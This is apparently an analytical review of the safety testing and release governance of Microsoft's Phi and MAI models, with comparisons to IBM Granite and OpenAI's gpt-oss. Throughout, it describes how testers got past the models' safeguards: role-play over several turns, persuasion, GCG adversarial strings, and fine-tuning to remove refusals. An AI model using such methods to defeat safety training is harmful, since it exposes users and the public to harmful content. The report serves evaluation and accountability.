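The red team tested Phi-3 only in English. When Microsoft released the multilingual Phi-3.5 models in August 2024, fluent speakers tested the MoE version by hand in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. They translated the same harmful requests into each language, tried well-known jailbreaks, and then used role-play over several turns, with some scenarios specific to Dutch or Chinese culture.

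The model usually refused direct requests and resisted the common jailbreaks in all four languages. It refused slightly more often in English, and its refusals were often in English even when the user had written in another language. Bullwinkel and colleagues were surprised at how well the safety training carried over, because all the post-training had been in English.

Role-play got past the model's safeguards in every language. Microsoft reports that testers used it to get sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech, but does not say how often it worked. Microsoft had already put Phi-3 through several rounds of break-fix, including multi-turn attacks, and Phi-3.5-MoE through the same process with the same data, but this evidently did not prevent role-play attacks.

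Results from automated tests were more mixed across languages. Phi-3.5-mini's defect rate for continuing harmful text was 0.6% in English, 1.5% in Chinese and 1.6% in Spanish. These rates are low, and lower than those of Mistral-Nemo, the larger model that Microsoft used for comparison. On XSafety, a set of about 2,800 malicious prompts in each language, Phi-3.5-mini refused 88.1% in German but only 60.0% in Japanese, though some of the responses it gave to the rest may have been harmless. Mistral-Nemo also did worse in Japanese and Chinese, so the problem isn't unique to Phi. Microsoft gives no English score for XSafety, so readers can't tell from this test how much less safe the model is outside English.

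Microsoft acknowledges that it did not test extensively in languages with less training material, and that English safety training may carry over less well to them.

### The limits Microsoft acknowledges

The break-fix paper ends with a long list of warnings. Phi-3 works less well outside standard American English and can reinforce stereotypes or invent facts. Most of the code in its training data is Python, so users should check any code it writes in other languages. Without further testing and work to reduce bias, it may also be unsuitable for decisions about credit, jobs, housing or legal rights.

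Microsoft also warns that long conversations can become repetitive or inconsistent, and suggests limiting the number of turns. A limit could also make a company's chatbot harder to attack through role-play, but someone running Phi-3 on their own laptop doesn't have to set one.

Microsoft says that misuse for fraud, spam and malware "may be possible", and makes developers responsible for ensuring that their applications don't break the law. It tells them to test the model for their own purposes and to consider adding safety classifiers, the same kind of protection Guardian provides for Granite.

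Microsoft judged that releasing Phi-3 would not meaningfully increase "marginal risk", the risk added to what people could already do without the model, given the availability of larger models and other public information. It also concluded from its tests and safety training that the benefits of release would outweigh the risks. Those tests measured refusals, harmful text and the ability to recognise harm, but not how much more an attacker could achieve with Phi-3 than without it.

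## The Phi-4 safety reports and Microsoft's release review

Microsoft has published most of its safety results for the Phi-4 models in short sections of the technical reports, rather than in a separate paper like the one on the break-fix cycle. Four reports cover releases from December 2024 to March 2026: Abdin, Aneja and colleagues' *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024); the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025), which also covers Phi-4-multimodal; Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues' *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025); and Aneja, Harrison and colleagues' *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026).

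| Model | Safety section | Harms named | Tests | Red team | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | About 375 words, one table | Hate, self-harm, sexual content, violence, copyright, jailbreaks | Simulated conversations | Microsoft's AI Red Team, for two weeks | Defect rates of 3.6% to 12.1% |
| Phi-4-mini, Phi-4-multimodal | About 1,200 words, six tables | Violence, sexual content, self-harm, hate, guesses about a speaker's private life | Simulated conversations, XSTest, eight languages, speech, images | Independent team inside Microsoft | Average defect rates of 3.75% and 4% |
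| Phi-4-reasoning | About 500 words | Jailbreaks, harmful content, copyright, hate speech | Simulated conversations, ToxiGen | None mentioned | "Minor regression" from Phi-4 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B | About 220 words, one table | Sexual, violent, hateful and self-harm content, copyright, jailbreaks, invented facts | Automated tests with text and images | Automated only | Defect rates of 1.4% and 4.5% |

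Microsoft disclosed the most about safety in its early 2025 report on Phi-4-mini and Phi-4-multimodal, and much less about later models. Some of the difference is reasonable, because that report covers two models and three kinds of input. But the 2026 model also accepts images, and its safety section is less than a fifth as long.

### Phi-4 compared with Phi-3

Microsoft tested Phi-4 with the same five kinds of simulated conversation as Phi-3. Phi-3-medium is the fairest comparison because it is the same size. DR-1 is again the share of responses with a severity of at least 1 out of 7, and DR-3 is the share with a severity of at least 3.

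| Test | Phi-3-medium | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness (0–5, higher is better) | 4.79 | 4.62 |
| Third-party material (DR-1) | 25.1% | 12.1% |
| Continuing harmful text (DR-3) | 1.0% | 3.6% |
| Summarising harmful text (DR-3) | 11.2% | 10.2% |
| Jailbreak (DR-1) | 11.1% | 7.3% |

Phi-4 reproduced third-party material half as often and was harder to jailbreak. But it continued harmful text more than three times as often, and its rate of 3.6% was the highest of the eight models in Microsoft's table. Microsoft doesn't comment on this result.

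The comparison between Phi-4 and the older models may not be quite fair. The older models' scores match those in the break-fix paper, where GPT-4 played the user and judged the responses. For Phi-4, Microsoft names GPT-4o in both roles. If Microsoft reused the old scores, the change of judge may explain some of the differences.

Microsoft's AI Red Team spent two weeks testing Phi-4 by posing as ordinary and hostile users. It found that the model behaved much like Phi-3 but had several "risky behaviors", which Microsoft addressed with more safety training. Microsoft doesn't name these behaviours or report how common they were after the training. It describes Phi-4's defences against jailbreaks, encoded prompts and multi-turn attacks as strong, but gives no success rates.

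The red team also tried GCG, an attack that uses a model's internal calculations to find a string of characters that defeats its safety training. The four Phi-3 scenarios included no attack of this kind. The testers generated strings on Phi-3-medium and found that they didn't work on Phi-4. Microsoft doesn't report running GCG on Phi-4 itself, which anyone who downloads the model can do.

### Phi-4-mini and Phi-4-multimodal

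For these models, Microsoft again had GPT-4o play a hostile user, then judge whether each response contained violence, sexual content, self-harm or hate. It repeated the test with well-known jailbreaks added to the prompts. The table gives the average defect rates for the four categories.

| Model | Without jailbreaks | With known jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 3.75% | 1.25% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 4% | 2.25% |
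| Phi-3.5-mini | 4% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.25% | 5.25% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5% | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 4.25% | 14% |

Jailbreaks made the two Phi-4 models safer. Microsoft suggests that the models detect jailbreaks and respond more cautiously. If so, the low rates may not hold for attacks they don't detect. The red team's findings support this concern. Phi-4-multimodal was more likely to give unwanted responses when testers manipulated the context or used persuasion. Persuasion worked mostly in French and Italian. Microsoft doesn't report how often either method succeeded.

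On XSTest, Phi-4-mini answered 13 of the 200 unsafe prompts and refused 52 of the 250 safe ones. Phi-3-mini answered 50 and refused 58, so the newer model did better on both counts. Llama 3.2 3B answered two more unsafe prompts than Phi-4-mini but refused 13 fewer safe ones.

Microsoft also translated its safety training data into seven more languages. Phi-4-mini's defect rate was lower than Phi-3.5-mini's in all seven, but it still varied from 2.25% in Italian to 6.25% in Chinese.

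Microsoft converted its written safety examples into synthetic speech to train Phi-4-multimodal for spoken requests. Microsoft acknowledges that it included no sounds other than voices and no jailbreaks designed for audio. The model's average defect rate for speech was 3.25%, compared with 1% for the much larger GPT-4o.

Another test checked whether Phi-4-multimodal would guess private facts from a person's voice. A speaker might say that fire is hot and then ask the model to infer their religion or medical condition. The model made such guesses for 27% of the prompts, and a system prompt reduced this to 0.4%.

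On the image tests, Phi-4-multimodal scored higher than Phi-3.5-Vision on RTVLM (6.39 against 5.44 out of 10) but slightly lower on VLGuard (8.91 against 9.10) and on Microsoft's private benchmark (7.96 against 8.16).

### A "minor regression" without figures

Microsoft reports a "minor regression" from Phi-4 to Phi-4-reasoning in simulated conversations testing for jailbreaks, harmful content and copyright, but gives no figures, so readers can't judge whether it is minor. It reports no such result for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which had further reinforcement learning on mathematics alone.

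The Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report gives scores for recognising hateful statements in ToxiGen. Phi-4-reasoning correctly identified 86.7% of the toxic statements, up from 72.6% for Phi-4, but its accuracy on harmless statements fell from 90.0% to 84.7%. A moderation service that used Phi-4-reasoning instead of Phi-4 might therefore delete more harmless posts simply because they mention a minority group.

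Microsoft acknowledges a weakness in using an automated judge to evaluate reasoning models. These models write long passages in which they may repeat a request or consider several possibilities, and the judge can mistake this for a violation or miss a real problem in so much text. Human testers could have helped, but Microsoft doesn't mention any for this model.

### The 2026 vision model

The last of Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B's three training stages covered long documents, tasks with several images, and safety. Aneja and colleagues name four public datasets for the safety part: Hateful Memes, VLGuard, Think-in-Safety and WildGuard. They cover recognising hateful content, refusing harmful requests and reasoning safely about hostile prompts. Microsoft also wrote examples of requests that the model should refuse. The stage used 3.2 million of the model's 68 million training examples, but Aneja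 and colleagues don't say how many of the 3.2 million concerned safety.

Naming the datasets helps readers interpret later tests. For example, Microsoft tested its earlier vision models with VLGuard, but a high VLGuard score would be weaker evidence of safety if the model had been trained on VLGuard data. Aneja and colleagues don't report a VLGuard score.

Microsoft tested the finished model with automated red teaming on Azure, in which software carries out the attacks. It reports a defect rate of 1.4% for text prompts and 4.5% for prompts with images. Both figures have the same description, "Automated content safety evaluation measuring safety policies", so it is unclear whether they include the tests for copyright and jailbreaks. Microsoft gives no separate results for those tests or for invented facts, and no scores from other models for comparison.

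Microsoft designed this model partly for agents that operate computers by reading the screen and choosing what to click. An attacker could hide instructions for such an agent in a web page. Aneja and colleagues mention testing "potentially harmful or misleading visual inputs", but don't say whether they tried this attack.

### What a 1.4% defect rate can mean

A defect rate is measured on a sample of prompts, and another sample would probably give a slightly different rate. A 95% confidence interval shows roughly which true rates are consistent with the result. The interval depends on the number of responses tested, which Aneja and colleagues don't give.

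For a measured rate *p* from *n* responses, one standard formula, the Wilson interval, is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

The table uses the Wilson formula with assumed test sizes of 200 and 2,000. A simpler formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works badly when defects are rare. For 3 defects in 200 responses, it gives 1.5% plus or minus 1.7 points, a range that includes impossible negative rates.

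| Assumed test | Defects | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 200 responses | 3 | 1.5% | 0.5% to 4.3% |
| Text, 2,000 responses | 28 | 1.4% | 1.0% to 2.0% |
| Images, 200 responses | 9 | 4.5% | 2.4% to 8.3% |
| Images, 2,000 responses | 90 | 4.5% | 3.7% to 5.5% |

No whole number of defects in 200 responses gives exactly 1.4%, so the first row uses the nearest possible result. The real test could have been even smaller, since one defect in 70 responses also rounds to 1.4%.

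Suppose a company expects 10,000 hostile prompts like the ones in the test. If Microsoft tested 200 responses, the company should plan for about 50 to 430 harmful responses. If Microsoft tested 2,000, the range narrows to about 100 to 200.

Readers also can't conclude that this model is safer than Phi-4-mini, which had an average defect rate of 3.75%. If the new model was tested on 200 responses, that rate would be inside its interval. With 2,000 responses, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the gap, but the two tests may have used different prompts. The comparison between text and images also depends on the number of responses, because a gap between 3 and 9 defects could plausibly be luck, while one between 28 and 90 almost certainly isn't.

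The uncertainty is even greater for a single category. If 50 of the prompts were about self-harm and none produced a defect, the true defect rate for self-harm could still be as high as about 6%.

These calculations account only for chance in the choice of prompts. A judge that misses harmful responses, or a prompt set that is too easy, would make the true range wider. Microsoft acknowledges in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* that its researchers found "significant validity gaps" in common red-teaming metrics and in tests that use a model as the judge.

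Microsoft reports uncertainty much better for mathematical ability than for safety. According to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, Microsoft ran one 30-question mathematics test 50 times because averages of only five runs could differ by 5 to 10 percentage points. It published the spread of results as well as the average, which took much more work than giving the number of safety prompts would.

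### Weapons and cyberattacks

None of the four safety sections mentions chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks or any other national security threat. The closest items are "step-by-step illegal advice", one of seven jailbreak topics for Phi-4, and "exploits", one of three areas the red team examined in Phi-4-multimodal. Illegal advice could include instructions for making a bomb or hacking a bank, but the other topics, such as child grooming and conspiracy theories, suggest Microsoft wasn't focusing on mass harm. "Exploits" could mean attacks on software or ways around the model's safeguards.

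Microsoft's reports have become less specific about cyber misuse since Phi-3, for which it listed phishing and cybersecurity among its red team's categories. Microsoft says it tested Phi-4 and Phi-4-mini across "dozens" of harm categories but names only some of them. It may have tested for weapons without saying so, but the reports give no results for such tests.

### The Responsible AI Standard and release review

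Microsoft also reviews models before release under its Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook for building AI. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) traces the Standard to 2019. Microsoft published a revised version in 2022, then added requirements for generative AI in 2023 and policies for model development in 2024. The Standard puts six principles into practice: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability.

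The process has four main steps, although teams may repeat the first three:

1. The team building the model identifies its risks.
2. The team measures those risks, for example with automated tests. The AI Red Team may also attack the model.
3. The team reduces the risks through safety training, filters or warnings to users.
4. Before release, staff from a central review programme check that the team has dealt with the risks.

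Some projects also go through a "Sensitive Uses" review, which applies if foreseeable use or misuse could affect somebody's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant injury, or restrict human rights. Helping somebody make a weapon would seem to meet the injury test. But Microsoft's example for that test is a workplace safety alert system, which suggests the review is mainly for particular applications rather than general-purpose models.

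The *Phi-4 Technical Report* contains some evidence of this process. It thanks the AI Red Team and a colleague from the Deployment Safety Board and the Office of Responsible AI for helping to evaluate and improve the model. It doesn't describe the board's decision or any conditions the board set.

Microsoft says in its 2025 transparency report that its oversight and review included "every Phi model release". The statement is in a list of the company's work in 2024, so it covers Phi-3, Phi-3.5 and the original Phi-4, but not Phi-4-mini or any later model. It is useful evidence that Microsoft didn't exempt small open models from review, but it doesn't show what reviewers looked for, how often they demanded changes or whether they ever stopped a release.

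### What changed in the 2026 edition

Microsoft published the next edition on 1 September 2026. The biggest change is a rewritten Responsible AI Standard. Its core requirements now apply to every model, platform and application, with extra requirements in certain situations, such as when a model can act as an agent. A separate Frontier Governance Framework covers advanced capabilities that could threaten national security.

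Staff now answer a few factual questions about a planned release, and software uses the answers to assign requirements. This should save time on low-risk products. But a wrong answer could lead to a weaker review, and Microsoft says it has added quality checks to help prevent this.

From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft handled nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features and more than 450 Sensitive Uses cases. Its AI Red Team carried out just over 100 operations in 2025. The periods don't match exactly, and one operation may cover several products, but most releases probably don't get a full exercise by the central red team. Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B may not have had one, since its report mentions only automated red teaming.

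Microsoft also reports more outside help. It worked with ten firms on general AI risks and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes on severe risks, including biological, chemical and cyber weapons, so it has access to the expertise needed to test Phi for these dangers. But none of the four Phi-4 reports mentions an outside tester, and the recent models Microsoft uses as examples in the 2026 edition are from its MAI and Fara families.

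Microsoft describes a broader shift from checks at release towards continuous governance, with more monitoring and faster responses to incidents. This approach suits hosted products such as Copilot better than downloaded copies of Phi, where the review before release matters more.

### What Microsoft asks of Phi's users

Microsoft's model card for Phi-4 describes it as a building block for products, mainly in English, that have limited memory or need fast responses. Microsoft warns that it hasn't designed or evaluated the model for every purpose. It says developers should test the model's accuracy, safety and fairness for their own use, especially if mistakes could cause harm, and follow the relevant laws.

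A developer building a medical chatbot, for example, would have to check the quality of its advice and decide whether Phi-4 is suitable. This division of work is fair up to a point, because Microsoft can't predict every product. But the developer needs to know what Microsoft has already tested, and two overall defect rates are little help in planning further tests.

The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* gives similar advice, such as using system prompts and content filters. It also says Microsoft doesn't intend Phi-4-multimodal to be used to sort people by race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation from their biometric data, such as their faces or voices.

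These warnings don't limit what users may do under the licence. The Phi-4 card states that nothing in it restricts or modifies the model's permissive MIT licence. A company that ignored the advice on testing might break the law or be sued by a customer, but it wouldn't breach its licence from Microsoft.

Microsoft has more control over its hosted services than over downloaded copies of Phi. In 2025 it reported that it had updated its code of conduct for enterprise AI services to ban social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or personal traits. The rule doesn't apply to downloaded copies.

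### Who checks Phi and who checks Granite

Microsoft relies on its own red team and central reviewers to check Phi. They are separate from the people who build the models and can examine a model closely before release. But they still work for Microsoft, and outsiders usually see only a short summary of their findings.

IBM tests Granite with its own staff and paid outsiders, and Schellman audits whether the company follows its procedures.

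The two arrangements would catch different mistakes. If a new model could write convincing phishing messages in French, Microsoft's red team could discover this before release, while an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would have no reason to test for it. If managers skipped a required safety test to meet a deadline, an outside auditor might notice that the test record was missing. Microsoft's reviewers should notice too, but the public would have to trust them to object.

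Microsoft could strengthen its release review for Phi by letting an outside firm audit it and publish the audit's scope and main findings. IBM would gain more from publishing safety scores for Granite 4.2. Both companies would still have to decide whether to test their models for help with weapons and cyberattacks, because auditors and review boards can only check the results of tests that have been run.

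## Tests for catastrophic capability, and why Granite and Phi fall outside them

None of the Granite and Phi documents described so far reports a test of whether the models could materially help someone cause mass harm. These tests mostly cover biological and chemical weapons and serious cyberattacks. Some also cover loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. Testers use safer tasks in place of building a weapon, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure, and compare the model's score with those of experts and other models.

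OpenAI's tests of its two gpt-oss models make a good comparison, because these models have the same Apache 2.0 licence as Granite.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked before the release whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

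"High" is a level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. A model reaches High in biology if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, beyond what they could manage without the model.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain OpenAI's method in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with good technical skills and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, who could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build a model like it from scratch. They then retrained gpt-oss as this attacker would. They rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, and found it could still answer difficult science questions. For biology, they also trained it on specialist material and taught it to search the web more effectively. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture-the-flag"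 puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI kept the altered models private.

One of the biology tests uses long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI released scored zero because it refused to answer, though the same refusals would have earned it a perfect score on a refusal benchmark. The fine-tuned version scored higher than the experts, who got about 20%.

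### What OpenAI found

OpenAI compared the fine-tuned models with o3, a closed model it had already judged below High. In biology, fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. It still scored well below the experts at correcting laboratory procedures.

Fine-tuning made little difference in cybersecurity. The score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, no model completed any task without hints. Wallace and colleagues point out that gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so removing its refusals did not help. Most of its failures were general ones, such as stopping too early or wasting time on slow commands.

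OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either area. OpenAI also found that at least one other open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to what open models could do in biology, but not much.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four further tests with OpenAI. On average, the fine-tuned models did about as well as o3, and three to five points better than the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. SecureBio and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, also commented on the research. This is more outside scrutiny than any Phi-4 report describes, but OpenAI did the fine-tuning and made the release decision itself.

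In OpenAI's tests, the training sets were fairly small, the tools were basic, and most of the biology questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. An attacker with better data might make the model more capable than OpenAI did. OpenAI also didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so it probably underestimated them and made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was.

Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models. If every developer releases a model slightly stronger than the last, no single release looks dangerous, but together the releases could take open models to a High or even Critical level. They add that small open models might eventually reach High too.

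A developer can also run a test that takes much less work. In March 2025, Google tested its Gemma 3 models, which have 1 to 27 billion parameters, with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and reported that the models had little knowledge of these subjects. The test gave the public some evidence about models roughly the size of Granite and Phi, though it did not involve worst-case fine-tuning.

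### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, IBM, Microsoft and 14 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to explain at what point a severe risk would become intolerable. The companies also agreed not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that point.

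The commitments are voluntary and cover only "frontier" AI, meaning models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Granite and Phi have never been in that class, so neither company promised to test them, but both promised to publish a framework.

Microsoft published a frontier AI safety policy in February 2025. It is less clear whether IBM kept its promise to publish one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies, including Microsoft and Nvidia but not IBM. The list may be out of date, since it cites an old version of Anthropic's policy. IBM may have published a policy since then, or one that METR didn't count.

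IBM has published a lot about governance since Seoul, including its answers to Stanford and the announcement of its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Neither sets a level of weapons or cyber capability that would stop a Granite release. The closest thing to such a limit is IBM's minimum AttaQ score.

### Which laws require these tests

Three laws impose duties concerning catastrophic risk, and each sets a threshold for training compute. The table also includes the lower threshold that the European Commission uses to decide which models count as general-purpose.

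| Training compute | Law | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | EU AI Act, under the Commission's guidelines | The Commission normally treats a model that generates text, speech, images or video as a general-purpose model |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | The law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", so the developer must test it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep it secure |
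| 10²⁶ FLOP | California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | The developer must publish a report on each new model, and a large developer must also publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risk |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers have similar duties |

Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so the EU law lets a developer argue that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP doesn't pose systemic risk, and it lets the Commission decide that a smaller model does.

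In the EU, developers of smaller general-purpose models must still normally keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The law waives the first two requirements if the developer uses a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, architecture and instructions for use. Granite's Apache 2.0 licence and Phi's MIT licence should both qualify.

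IBM and Microsoft therefore still need a copyright policy and a public training summary for these models, but neither duty requires them to test the models with questions about weapons. For models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, such as Phi-4, the deadline is 2 August 2027. Granite 4.0 and its successors came out later, so the duties already apply to them.

IBM and Microsoft also signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in 2025. Developers can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter calls for tests of catastrophic capability, but only for models with systemic risk, so signing didn't commit either company to testing Granite or Phi in this way.

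### How much compute Granite and Phi used

Rough estimates are enough to place the models among these thresholds. IBM reports about 15 trillion training tokens for Granite 4.1. If that figure applies to the 30B model, the rule of thumb used earlier for Granite 3.0 8B gives:

6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Microsoft reports that it trained Phi-4 on 1,920 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 21 days. An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second in the number format that developers commonly use for training. Real training runs achieve only part of this, and 40% is a reasonable assumption:

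1,920 × 21 days × 86,400 seconds × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 = 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The table adds two other models for comparison. Training the larger gpt-oss model took about 2.1 million H100-hours, and the estimate again assumes 40% utilisation. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports that MAI-Thinking-1, a much bigger Microsoft model, has 34.7 billion active parameters and was trained on 33.55 trillion tokens before reinforcement learning.

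| Model | Estimated compute | Compared with 10²³ | Share of 10²⁵ | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 14 times as much | 14% | 1.4% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 27 times as much | 27% | 2.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 30 times as much | 30% | 3.0% |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 7.0 × 10²⁴ | 70 times as much | 70% | 7.0% |

Phi-4 and Granite 4.1 30B are thus large enough to count as general-purpose models in the EU, but well below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold at which the law presumes systemic risk. The assumptions would have to be badly wrong to change this. Even if every chip had run at full speed for all 21 days, Phi-4 would have used 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Granite 4.1 30B would have needed about 56 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Granite 4.2 30B's total is somewhat higher because of later training, but its post-training would have to use nearly three times as much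 compute as the original run to reach the threshold.

The estimate for gpt-oss is almost the same as the one for Granite 4.1 30B. OpenAI tested gpt-oss under its own policy, and no compute threshold seems to have required it to.

### Microsoft's framework and what triggers it

Microsoft's policy is the Frontier Governance Framework, which applies to its most advanced models. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), the current version, tracks five capabilities:

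- Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.
- Help with highly disruptive or destructive cyberattacks.
- Advanced autonomy, including the ability to do AI research.
- Loss of control.
- Manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale.

Microsoft added loss of control and manipulation in 2026, and is still working out how to test for them and what level of risk to accept.

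An assessment starts with general benchmarks in areas such as science, planning and software engineering. Microsoft treats strong results as a warning sign, on the theory that a model needs these skills before it can do anything catastrophic. If a model performs at the frontier, staff test it for the tracked capabilities and rate each one low, medium, high or critical. The testing should include fine-tuning or extra tools to bring out the model's full ability, within the resources a realistic attacker would have.

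For CBRN weapons, Microsoft rates a model medium risk if it gives an existing expert some help with a known threat, and high risk if it gives meaningful help to somebody with a general science education. Microsoft can release a model rated high or critical only after reducing the risk to medium or low, and says it will pause development if it can't reduce the risk that far.

This process would need some changes for an open model. Microsoft's examples of ways to reduce risk include refusals, abuse monitoring and releasing a model to trusted users first, none of which it could enforce on downloaded copies of Phi.

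A model has to trigger the first assessment before any of this happens. The original version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) required that assessment for any model that Microsoft was optimising for frontier capabilities or otherwise expected to have them, and for any model that used more than 10²⁶ FLOP in its main training run. It defined frontier capabilities as a significant jump beyond the best existing models in one general capability, or better performance than those models in most of them.

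The 2026 version drops both tests. It covers models that fall under the frontier rules in laws such as those of the EU, California and New York. It also covers a fine-tuned model if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

The new version should cover more models by compute because the EU threshold is a tenth of Microsoft's old one. But Microsoft has dropped a trigger based on what it expects a model to do. A small model that was unexpectedly good at biology could have met the old test, but it would normally fall outside the new one unless a regulator singled it out or Microsoft had built it with a lot of fine-tuning.

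### Whether any Phi model met the trigger

No Phi model appears to have met it. Microsoft announced Phi-4 before it published the framework. Phi-4-reasoning came out two months after the framework, but it was built on Phi-4, whose training used about 1% of the compute threshold. Phi-4-reasoning did well for its size, but matching o3-mini on a benchmark wasn't a jump beyond the best models of the time.

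Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B came out in March 2026, after the revision, so the rule on fine-tuning is relevant. A third of Phi-4's estimated compute is about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to train the 15B model on about 5 trillion tokens. Microsoft used 68 million examples, which would have had to average about 75,000 tokens each, the length of a novel, to reach that total. The training almost certainly used far less compute than that.

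These are inferences, because Microsoft names no Phi model in either version of the framework. Microsoft does say that many of its models are built for speed and efficiency rather than advanced capabilities, and that its general AI governance programme covers them. Phi fits that description well. The safety tests and release reviews described earlier were part of that programme.

### What Microsoft published for MAI-Thinking-1

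MAI-Thinking-1 is a useful check on whether Microsoft publishes capability tests for stronger models. Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's MAI models, announced it in June 2026 as its first reasoning model. It has about a trillion total parameters and was still the reasoning model listed on the division's website that November. Free Press Journal reported that it was in private preview on Microsoft's cloud and that customers would be able to tune its weights.

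Microsoft AI says, without explaining why, that structured tests of dangerous capability and uplift (how much the model would help an attacker) "are out of scope for this release". This is still clearer than the Phi reports, which don't mention such tests.

The safety work it did publish is more detailed than anything in the Phi-4 reports:

- It compared the model with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on eight kinds of harm, including CBRN weapons and cyber harm. The comparison measured both how safely each model handled risky requests and how often it refused harmless ones. CBRN was among the areas where MAI-Thinking-1 improved most on Sonnet.
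- It tried about 9,500 jailbreak prompts. Simple ones worked 4.4% of the time, and attacks that adapted to the model's responses or ran over several turns worked 26.8% of the time. Sonnet's rates were 5.7% and 26.4%.
- Its own red team and outside annotators ran more than 2,170 scenarios, each lasting 5 to 10 turns. They mostly worked in English and didn't test the model's use of software tools.
- Microsoft's AI Red Team and outside firms tested it separately, including for cyber misuse. They found that the model gave harmful answers in languages such as Yoruba and Burmese to requests that it reliably refused in English. Microsoft AI says more training closed much of this gap.

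All of this measures the model's output rather than its capability.

The short *MAI-thinking-1 model card* adds very little. It refers readers to the technical report for safety and lists "The provider has not supplied this information" under both the acceptable-use policy and the public summary of training data. Microsoft may have planned to add them before a wider release.

It is unclear whether MAI-Thinking-1 was subject to the Frontier Governance Framework. The estimate of 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP is below the EU threshold of 10²⁵, but it excludes reinforcement learning, which also counts towards the total. The model would have crossed the threshold if reinforcement learning used about 43% as much compute as the earlier training. This is possible, because Microsoft AI trained three specialist models with reinforcement learning, some of them over thousands of steps. The safety sections of its report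 don't give the model a risk rating under the framework.

### What each company has given as a reason

The lack of published tests could have three explanations: the law doesn't require them, the company's own policy doesn't call for them, or the company thinks the model is too weak to add much risk. All three could be true of the same model. The table compares these explanations with what each company has said.

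| Explanation | Microsoft on Phi | IBM on Granite |
|---|---|---|
| No legal duty | Fits the estimates, but Microsoft hasn't offered it as a reason | Fits the estimates, but the Granite documents don't offer it as a reason |
| No trigger in company policy | Implied by the framework, which leaves less capable models to the general programme | The Granite documents contain no such trigger |
| Model too weak | Stated for Phi-3, and suggested by red-team staff for small models in general | Not stated in the Granite documents |

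Microsoft has come closest to explaining why its models fall outside these tests. In 2024 it judged that Phi-3 added little risk. None of the four Phi-4 safety sections repeats that judgement, although Phi-4 and its reasoning versions are considerably more capable than Phi-3.

IBM's silence leaves more possibilities open, including private tests or a judgement that it never published.

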